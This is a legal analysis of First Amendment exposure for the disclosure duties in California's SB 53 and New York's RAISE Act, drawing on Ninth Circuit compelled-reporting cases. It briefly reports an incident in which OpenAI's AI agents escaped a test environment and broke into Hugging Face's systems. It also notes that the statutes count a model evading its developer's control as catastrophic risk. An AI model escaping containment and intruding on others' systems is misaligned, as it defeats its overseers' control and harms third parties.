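# Which Duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Are Most Exposed to Constitutional Challenge

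## The two laws and the free-speech tests they face

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The largest companies that train these models must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk of catastrophe, issue a transparency report when they release a model, and notify the state of serious incidents. California's law also protects employee whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027.

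Most of the duties in the two laws require companies to write something down and give it to the public or to an official. Neither law sets a technical standard that a model has to meet before release. The disclosure duties raise a constitutional problem because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A challenger could also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily (the dormant Commerce Clause) or that federal law displaces it (preemption). A duty's litigation exposure is the chance that someone challenges it in court, together with the chance that the challenge succeeds. Exposure varies a good deal among the duties, because having to publish a model's release date is very different from having to publish a judgment about its potential to cause mass death.

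### Who must comply, and what it costs not to

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment that replaced RAISE's original wording, share their main definitions almost word for word. Under both, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

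Companies that only license, host or build applications on somebody else's model are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Unlike SB 53, RAISE has a territorial clause, which limits it to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. RAISE also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

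Most of the safety duties turn on the term "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

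- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Some summaries treat the casualty threshold and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, although a risk must meet both requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, does this, which makes the category look much wider than it is. Neither statute counts a risk from information that the public can already find in much the same form without using a foundation model. Both also exclude what the federal government lawfully does, and harm from a model working with other software unless the model materially contributed to it. A fall in a company's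 share value does not count as property damage.

In California, only the attorney general can sue to enforce the disclosure duties, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. New York's attorney general can sue on the same grounds, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a required disclosure statement or not correcting a false one.

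Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but neither law's civil penalty for the shared duties applies to them.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state has opened a registration portal that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must use by January 1, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

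### How RAISE came to resemble SB 53

Many summaries of RAISE describe the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which differs from the current law. That bill had no revenue test. It covered models above the same computing threshold if their training had also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the bill was also stricter on developers than SB 53. It prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

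Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign bills on such terms, and the legislature passes the agreed changes in its next session as a "chapter amendment." For some months, lawyers were therefore preparing for a different text from the one she had signed. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published two weeks after the signing, warned at the start that the statute as enacted still used the compute-cost thresholds, and analyzed the promised version instead.

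Lawmakers introduced the amendment in the Assembly on January 6, 2026, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S. 8828, on January 8. S. 8828 passed its second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repealed the entire 2025 article and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from California. It also moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to January 1, 2027.

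The final RAISE Act drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, the compute-cost threshold and the eight-figure penalties. It also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState points out. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to register with the state and pay for their own oversight. The act is now mostly a disclosure law, so a challenge to it would raise many of the same questions as a challenge to SB 53.

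The RAISE Act may be amended again. A bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would impose daily penalties, require annual outside audits, and extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It was still a proposal in November 2026.

### The duties side by side

The SB 53 sections below are in California's Business and Professions Code unless the table cites the Labor Code. The RAISE sections are in New York's General Business Law, as amended.

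| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE | Who must comply | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish, follow and update a safety framework | § 22757.12(a)–(b) | § 1421(1)–(2) | Large frontier developers | Public |
| Publish a basic transparency report at a model's release | § 22757.12(c)(1) | § 1421(3)(a) | All frontier developers | Public |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | § 22757.12(c)(2) | § 1421(3)(b) | Large frontier developers | Public |
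| Send the state periodic summaries of risk from internal use of models | § 22757.12(d) | § 1422(2) | Large frontier developers | Confidential |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | § 22757.12(e)(1)(A) | § 1421(4)(a)(i) | All frontier developers | Applies to statements of either kind |
| Make no such statement about following the safety framework | § 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | § 1421(4)(a)(ii) | Large frontier developers | Applies to statements of either kind |
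| Explain redactions and keep the full text for five years | § 22757.12(f) | § 1421(5) | Any frontier developer that redacts | Explanation public, full text private |
| Report critical safety incidents | § 22757.13(c) | § 1422(3) | All frontier developers | Confidential; the state publishes or reports aggregates |
| Do not silence or punish whistleblowers; tell covered staff their rights | Labor Code § 1107.1(a)–(d) | None | All frontier developers | Internal notice; reports to the state confidential |
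| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Labor Code § 1107.1(e) | None | Large frontier developers | Internal |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of oversight costs | None | § 1428 | Large frontier developers | The state publishes a list of filers |

"Confidential" here means that the document is exempt from the state's public-records law. Officials can still share it with other government bodies. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports on internal-use risk "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably still read the exemption to cover them, because the same act requires a channel for submitting them confidentially.

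### Compelled speech and the three tests

Compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make. A law that requires a company to publish information about its products compels speech, even if the information is true and the company would have published it anyway. Such a law can still be constitutional, but a court must test it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests, which vary widely in strictness.

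Suppose a city orders every bakery to post a sign listing the allergens in each loaf, and one baker sues.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what a speaker must say. The city would have to show that the sign requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing fatal allergic reactions is surely compelling, so the argument would be about tailoring. The baker's lawyer would point out that the city could publish the lists itself, or require bakers to answer only when a customer asks. If either would protect customers about as well, the ordinance would fail. Most laws fail this test, including some that most people would think sensible.

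Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, meaning speech tied closely enough to a commercial transaction to receive less protection. The test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a Supreme Court case about an electric utility's advertising. The government must have a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without regulating more than necessary. A city rule requiring a baker to post an allergen sign at the point of sale would have a good chance of passing. If the city also demanded the full recipe and the name of every flour supplier, the baker could argue that a shorter sign would serve the city's interest.

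The lightest test is *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. The government can compel a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The ordinance passes easily because nobody disputes that the rye loaf contains sesame, and a small sign costs little. But if the city changes the sign to read "White bread endangers your children's health", the baker can object that the claim is contested and that the city is making him state its opinion. He has a fair argument that *Zauderer* no longer applies. If so, the court would apply one of the harder tests.

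Much of the dispute in these cases is therefore about which test applies. A court must first decide whether the disclosure is commercial speech. The core of that category is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Judges also consider whether the speech promotes a product or has an economic motive, but they disagree about how far the category extends beyond its core. A report that a company posts on its website for regulators, journalists and researchers does not closely resemble an advertisement.

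If the speech is commercial, the court must then choose between *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*. Sokhansanj and Arnold also describe a split over this choice. Some courts apply *Zauderer* to compelled commercial disclosures generally and *Central Hudson* to restrictions. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* to any disclosure that does not qualify. Some judges and business litigants would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has applied it. This is a minority view, but if it prevailed, many ordinary labeling rules would be harder to defend.

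The word "uncontroversial" has caused the most uncertainty. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. That decision could be read as limited to political disputes, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, at first seemed to read it that way. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule that phone retailers warn customers about radiofrequency exposure, although scientists disagreed about the danger. Courts later struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, reasoning that scientific disagreement also counts as controversy. Which reading courts adopt matters a great deal for laws about AI catastrophe, because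 experts disagree sharply about that subject. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit addressed compelled corporate disclosure again in a ruling on California's climate-reporting laws.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges in the recent cases seem more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful, or that otherwise undercut the company's own message, than of disclosures that tell customers how a product works. They note that this is not a formal rule. In the bakery example, judges would probably be more suspicious of the sign about children's health, which implies the bread is harmful, than of the sesame sign, which describes the bread.

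### Suing before the state enforces the law

A company can challenge a law in court before breaking it or being penalized, but it needs standing. In federal court, that means a concrete injury that the defendant causes and a ruling can remedy. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a credible threat of enforcement can be enough of an injury if the plaintiff intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids. For a disclosure law, that act is staying silent. A large frontier developer that wants to keep its risk assessments private, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for doing so, should meet this standard fairly easily.

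Plaintiffs usually sue the state attorney general. States are immune from most suits in federal court, but under *Ex parte Young* (1908) a plaintiff can ask a federal judge to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. A trade group can also sue if at least one of its members could, the case is relevant to the group's purpose, and the members don't need to take part individually.

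Technology companies regularly sue to block state laws. In early November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok challenged a California law on addictive social media features about eight weeks before it was due to take effect (Los Angeles Times, *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, 2026). The trade group NetChoice is challenging a California law that more closely resembles the AI laws, which requires social media platforms to display mental-health warnings. NetChoice argues that the state cannot force platforms to act as its mouthpiece, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

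The first major decision in such a case is usually whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, how the hardships balance, and where the public interest lies. A challenger that is likely to win on free-speech grounds tends to meet the other tests too, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. SB 53 has applied to developers for almost a year, so one that asked for emergency relief now would have to explain why it had waited. Delay would be less of a problem in a challenge to RAISE, at least until companies have registered and begun to file.

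A challenger must also decide how much of the law to attack. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder to win a facial free-speech challenge to a law. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. For statutes that require companies to disclose both release dates and risk assessments, this favors suits against particular duties, or against a duty as it applies to one company.

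Smaller frontier developers have duties under both laws, but the penalty clauses do not cover them, so they would find it harder to show a credible threat of enforcement. They still face some threat, since both statutes preserve the state's remedies under other laws and an attorney general might try to use those. Employees can enforce the whistleblower sections through their own lawsuits, so a developer that wanted to challenge those sections in advance would first have to identify a state official with power to enforce them. Companies that only use frontier models have no disclosure duty to challenge.

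The federal government, which has opposed state regulation of AI, can sue a state to defend the supremacy of federal law without being threatened with a penalty, though its right to press a private company's free-speech claim is much less clear. Any developer can also wait and raise the Constitution as a defense if the attorney general sues. Waiting saves the cost of an early lawsuit, but the developer must comply in the meantime or risk penalties.

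### What happens to the rest of the law

Both legislatures tried to keep the remaining duties in force if a court strikes one down. Section 5 of SB 53 makes the act severable, so if a court holds a provision or one of its applications invalid, everything that can operate without it stays in force. Section 4 of S. 8828 limits a judgment to the "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" directly involved in the case.

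Courts give severability clauses weight but don't treat them as conclusive, and federal judges follow state law on severability. California courts consider whether the invalid part is grammatically, functionally and volitionally separable, meaning that the remaining text makes sense, can work on its own, and would have been enacted alone by the legislature. New York courts follow a 1920 opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on the state's highest court, and consider whether the legislature would have wanted the rest enforced if it had foreseen that part of the law would be struck down.

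Most of the duties in the table would pass. Incident reporting, for instance, does not depend on anything in a transparency report. The public risk summaries are harder to separate, because they cover assessments that the developer conducts under its safety framework. If a court struck down the duty to have a framework, a company that then dropped its framework would have much less to summarize. Still, a challenger who wants to strike down either act entirely will probably have to defeat its provisions one by one.

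By its own terms, SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or to the extent that federal law preempts it. The New York text has no such provision.

### Whether anyone has sued

No suit against either law appears in news coverage up to November 30, 2026. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold named only one AI transparency law then under challenge, California's training-data statute AB 2013, which Elon Musk's xAI is fighting in the Ninth Circuit. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, covers the coming deadlines without mentioning any litigation.

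Two recent cases could be mistaken for constitutional challenges to these laws. In one, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state's claims rest on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Press accounts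 don't make clear whether the complaint also alleges violations of SB 53. If it does, OpenAI could raise a constitutional defense, and a state court in San Francisco might issue the first ruling on the statute.

In the other case, a group of nonprofits asked the same court in November to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes a claim under California's unfair competition law that doesn't challenge any disclosure duty.

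No lawsuit has surfaced, perhaps partly because SB 53 changed little for the companies it covers. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company gains little by suing over a document it would have published anyway. Companies could have more reason to sue once an attorney general seeks a penalty over a framework's contents. The search for lawsuits covered news and legal commentary, not court dockets, so it could have missed a complaint that no outlet covered or one filed in December.

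## Appeals court rulings on compelled company reports

No court has ruled on either AI law, so the best guide is a group of recent cases about other laws that make companies write reports. The Ninth Circuit has decided four since August 2024, on greenhouse gases, drug prices, content moderation and risks to children online. Challengers won on the reports in two cases, lost in one, and got a split result in the newest. A federal judge hearing a challenge to SB 53 would have to follow all four, because the Ninth Circuit's published opinions bind federal trial courts in California unless the full appeals court or the Supreme Court overrules them. Judges in New York, which is in a different circuit, could consider the rulings but wouldn't have to follow them.

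### The November 2026 climate ruling

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, concerns two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies doing business in the state with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. SB 53 uses the same $500 million figure for large frontier developers. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

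SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, such as furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the supply chain, from a supplier's factory to a customer's use of the product. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the day after the ruling, and Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

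The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Otis Wright, a trial judge in Los Angeles, refused to block either law. The groups then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where they objected to having to voice the state's preferred views on climate change, and also applied to the Supreme Court. They withdrew the Supreme Court application after the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 in November 2025 during the appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

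Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion a year later, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only which free-speech claims were likely to succeed. The trial court still has to rule on the merits.

### Why reports of a company's own emissions passed

The majority treated emissions reports as commercial speech, even though they don't advertise or offer anything for sale. It reasoned that Scope 1 and 2 figures are facts about a company's own operations that bear on decisions to invest in it. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that these disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may indicate lower returns. The majority also noted that no company had to accept blame for its emissions,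 attach moral significance to them or endorse the state's climate policy.

This reasoning could help a state defend an AI law. If a report can be commercial speech because investors need it, commercial speech covers much more than labels and advertisements. AI developers raise large sums from investors, who presumably want to know if a company's main product could cause a disaster. The majority also rejected the argument that California should have limited the duty to publicly traded companies, so a privately held AI developer would have trouble making it.

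The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test should apply, so the argument over the word "uncontroversial" remains unresolved. The court accepted that California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate information and reducing emissions. It rejected the state's third proposed interest, preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. Some of the conduct that California complained about, such as lobbying against climate bills while advertising a green brand, was not inherently misleading, Morrison Foerster reports.

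California relied on studies to show that the reports would reduce emissions. The studies found reductions of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting, and the court credited them. The business groups replied that the state could have published its own estimates instead of making companies speak. The majority did not think intermediate scrutiny required the state to do so.

A state defending SB 53 or RAISE would have a harder time producing such evidence. Many companies have reported emissions for years, so researchers can measure what happened afterward, but nobody can yet measure how much a published safety framework reduces the chance of an event that kills more than 50 people. The state would probably rely more on its interest in informing investors, customers and the public, and would need its own evidence before claiming that developers mislead people about safety.

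### Why supply-chain and climate-risk reports failed

Scope 3 emissions come from suppliers, customers and others outside the reporting company. The majority found these emissions too loosely connected to the company's own operations and capital transactions for reports about them to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

The requirement failed that test largely because the emissions figures would be unreliable. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers and contractors or estimate their emissions from industry averages. The majority found neither method accurate enough to justify compelling the reports when California could encourage voluntary reporting or produce estimates itself. It also thought Scope 3 emissions affected a company's risks too remotely to matter much to investors. California had also offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

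The state's ability to produce its own estimates therefore helped to defeat the Scope 3 requirement, although it had not defeated the requirements for Scopes 1 and 2. The results differed partly because strict scrutiny leaves a legislature much less choice among reasonable methods. A company also knows better than any agency how much fuel it burned, but it may know little more than the agency about a supplier's supplier.

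SB 261 failed for a different reason. It required companies to predict uncertain matters, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their business models and strategy. According to WilmerHale, the majority called this content "subjective ideological assessments" and said the law made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". It classified the reports as noncommercial speech, even though they were about the company itself and investors care about a company's financial risks.

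Under strict scrutiny, the majority again pointed to voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive way to inform investors. It also reasoned that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly.

That last point could make the AI laws harder to defend. A rule about conduct can restrict speech less than a disclosure requirement does, though legislators often choose disclosure because it seems less intrusive than telling companies what they may build. A challenger could cite New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky deployment to show that the state had another way to pursue safety, even though most developers would much rather publish a report than face such a ban.

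The ruling leaves some doubt about which feature of SB 261 mattered most. The reports the law required were predictive, called for value judgments, and concerned a subject that divides the political parties. An assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is predictive but less obviously ideological. A state would therefore want to read the ruling as mainly about ideology, while a developer would want to read it as mainly about prediction.

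### The partial dissent and the next steps

Judge Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253, including the reports on a company's own emissions. National Law Review reports that, in his view, emissions data does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. This objection is serious because usefulness alone would be a very loose test. Investors might find almost anything about a company useful, including its executives' politics. The majority's test is tighter because it also requires facts about the company's own operations, but a higher court could still decide that the speech needs a closer connection to a sale.

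Judge Bennett accepts that some speech outside advertising is commercial. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a city ordinance that requires app companies to have a policy on deactivating workers' accounts. He dissented in part there too, because he thought the requirement compelled speech and raised serious constitutional questions. But he agreed with the majority's alternative reasoning that any such speech would be commercial and subject to intermediate scrutiny. A deactivation policy affects dealings between a company and the people who work through its app, which may be why he found it easier to classify as commercial than emissions data.

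California lost on Scope 3 and SB 261, and the business groups lost on Scopes 1 and 2, so either side could ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger "en banc" panel. Any petition was due by November 23, 2026, unless the court extended the deadline. The Dispute Index entry updated that day still described rehearing as a possibility, and no report of a petition had appeared by the end of the month. Either side could also ask the Supreme Court to review the points it lost.

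Meanwhile, the trial court must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, the whole law could fall, including the Scope 1 and 2 requirements that companies have just complied with. SB 253 has a severability clause, as SB 53 does, so the decision will give some indication of how well such a clause protects the rest of a California law when a federal court blocks one of its disclosure duties.

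### Oregon's drug-price reports

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) is the best recent precedent for a state defending a reporting law. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report on any drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply (or a shorter course of treatment) and had a net price increase of 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. The state generally posts the reports online.

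The manufacturer must report mostly figures, including the drug's price, its sales revenue and profit, the direct costs of making and marketing it, and the ten highest prices paid for it in other countries. It must also give the factors that contributed to the price increase. Oregon's regulations require a narrative explanation of all the major factors behind the decision, including nonfinancial ones.

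PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, sued in December 2019 and focused its free-speech argument on that explanation. The trial judge, Michael Mosman, agreed that the reports were commercial speech, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the law made companies speak on a controversial topic and justify their side of it. He held that the requirement failed intermediate scrutiny because Oregon had not shown how the reports would directly advance its goals or that the law was narrowly tailored to those goals.

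Judge Mosman struck down the entire reporting requirement, although PhRMA had discussed only the explanation in its motion. He found that Oregon had waived its severability argument by raising it too late. The appeals court reversed his judgment, but his decision shows that a court may not separate valid duties from invalid ones unless the attorney general asks in time.

On appeal, Judge Lucy Koh wrote for a two-to-one majority that product-specific economic information about drugs on the market is commercial speech. The majority upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, including the requirement to provide an explanation as well as figures, so it saw no need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

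Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the free-speech claim. He thought that what he called the law's pricing strategy disclosure requirement compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. He would have upheld five items:

- the drug's name, price and yearly increase;
- its time on the market;
- its total sales revenue;
- its introductory price and later increases;
- the ten highest foreign prices.

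That list omits the explanation of the increase, but also the manufacturer's costs and profit, which are ordinary figures. A judge who followed this approach would review an AI transparency report item by item and might object to some items that call only for facts.

PhRMA also argued that Oregon would be taking its members' property if it published their trade secrets. All three judges rejected this facial challenge. Manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and Oregon had never published any of the information they covered. SB 53 and RAISE both allow developers to redact what they publish, so a similar argument against either law would be difficult to make.

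PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and the justices have asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's views. The Court could use the dispute between Judge Koh and Judge Bea to decide how far commercial speech extends beyond offers and advertisements. If it limited the category to speech that proposes a transaction, the reasoning that let the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements stand would no longer hold, and most of the disclosure duties in the AI laws would face strict scrutiny. A win for Oregon would help the states less than a loss would hurt them, because a drug's price is much more closely tied to a sale than a developer's opinion about catastrophic risk is.

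### Two California reporting laws that failed in 2024

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered AB 587, which required social media companies to report on their content moderation to California's attorney general. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, a company had to say how its terms of service defined and addressed hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and supply statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category. The trial court had let the law stand under *Zauderer*, but the appeals panel held that the reports on these categories were noncommercial speech and that requiring them likely failed strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the panel suggested a state could require companies to disclose their terms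 of service and existing moderation policies. California had gone further by making companies address politically charged subjects in categories it had chosen. The panel thought the state could have asked whether a company moderated such content without making it define the categories.

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, concerned reports that only the state would see. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess how services that children were likely to use might harm them, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The attorney general could demand the assessment, which the law kept confidential. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because it made businesses "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. The panel vacated most of the trial judge's injunction against the rest of the act.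 The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated that order to the extent that it treated the entire law as unconstitutional, Legal Newsline reports.

Keeping a report confidential therefore doesn't take it outside the First Amendment. This matters for the AI laws, which have developers send incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use only to the state. But the *NetChoice* reports were unusual because they required a business to decide which of other people's speech was harmful and then do something about it, which came close to making the business a censor for the state. A report that someone has stolen a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) does not raise that concern.

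### Questions for any reporting duty

The rulings suggest four questions about a reporting duty: whether it concerns the company's own operations, whether it calls for facts or for predictions and opinions, whether the information is closely connected to a transaction, and whether the state could achieve its aim with less compelled speech. The answers to the first three mostly determine which test a court applies.

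| Required report | Company's own operations? | Fact or judgment? | Connection to a transaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Yes | Fact | Investment in the company | Likely valid under intermediate scrutiny |
| Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | No, mainly other companies' | Data or estimates | Too remote | Likely invalid under strict scrutiny |
| Climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Yes | Prediction and judgment | Not enough to make the reports commercial | Likely invalid under strict scrutiny |
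| Drug-price increases (Oregon) | Yes | Mostly fact, with an explanation | Drugs on sale | Valid under intermediate scrutiny |
| Content moderation by category (AB 587) | Yes, but about users' speech | Statistics and contested definitions | Not enough to make the reports commercial | Likely invalid under strict scrutiny |
| Risks to children (Design Code Act) | Partly, with a focus on harmful content | Judgment | Not enough to make the reports commercial | Likely invalid under strict scrutiny |

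In these cases, every reporting requirement survived if the judges classified the report as commercial speech and failed if they classified it as noncommercial. The argument about alternatives never changed the result. A company challenging an AI law would therefore focus mainly on showing that the report is not commercial speech.

The question about a company's own operations is harder to answer for AI than for fuel use. A developer trains and tests its model, so the test results describe its own work. But many of the catastrophes the statutes cover would also involve someone else, such as a customer who uses the model to make a weapon. A challenger could compare a report on that danger to Scope 3 reporting, because the danger depends on what other people do. The state would answer that the report is about what the developer's own product can do, which the developer knows better than anyone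 else. That answer seems stronger for test results than for estimates of how likely misuse is.

Asking whether a company can answer from its own records may separate facts from judgments better than asking whether the answer is in numbers or words. Oregon's narrative explanations survived, while Scope 3's numbers did not. A drug company can look up why it raised a price last year, but no company has a record of how future climate legislation will affect it. An AI developer can likewise look up a model's release date or whether an outside evaluator tested it, but not whether the model will contribute to a disaster.

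A summary of an assessment the developer has already done falls somewhere in between. It is a fact that the company reached its conclusion, even if that conclusion is a prediction. The suggestion in *X Corp.* about existing policies helps the state. The challenger's best reply is that the company made the assessment only because the law, or a framework the law requires, obliged it to.

Whether a report is closely enough connected to a transaction will depend partly on when it is issued and who sees it. Developers publish a transparency report when they release a model, as customers are deciding whether to use it. A confidential summary of the risks from a developer's internal use of a model does not accompany a sale, and investors never see it.

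If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the alternatives from the climate case would have close equivalents in AI. A government body could test models itself and publish the results, much as California could estimate emissions. States could also rely on voluntary disclosure. California's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks could weaken its case, because a challenger would cite it as proof that voluntary disclosure works. The state would reply that companies can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and that government testers would still depend on developers for access and information.

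### Facts rather than judgments

Five months before the climate ruling, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to write disclosure duties that require facts rather than judgments. They also recommended tying disclosures to AI products and how companies develop them, especially where the information would help customers, and advised against forcing companies to adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They thought training-data laws like the one xAI is challenging would be easier to defend if they required companies to disclose where the data came from rather than whether it might be biased.

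The ruling mostly supports the essay's advice. The duty to report a company's own emissions survived because it required facts, and SB 261 failed because it required predictions and opinions. But limiting a duty to facts is not enough. The Scope 3 duty covered quantities of gas and still failed, because the gas came from other companies. The Oregon case, which predates the essay, suggests that the advice can also be too cautious, because a state can sometimes make a company explain its reasons for a past decision about its own product.

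Their advice about customers also turned out to be narrower than necessary. The majority in the climate case relied on the needs of investors, who may never buy anything from the company. Unless a higher court adopts Judge Bennett's view, a state can defend an AI disclosure as useful to investors even if it would mean little to an ordinary user.

The warning about government framing is the hardest to apply to SB 53 and RAISE. Both laws define "catastrophic risk" and require large developers to report on it using that definition, even if they would have categorized the dangers differently. A challenger would compare this to the categories that California imposed on social media companies. The state would point out that its definition is based on deaths and dollar amounts, and that a developer can report that it found no such risk.

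## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

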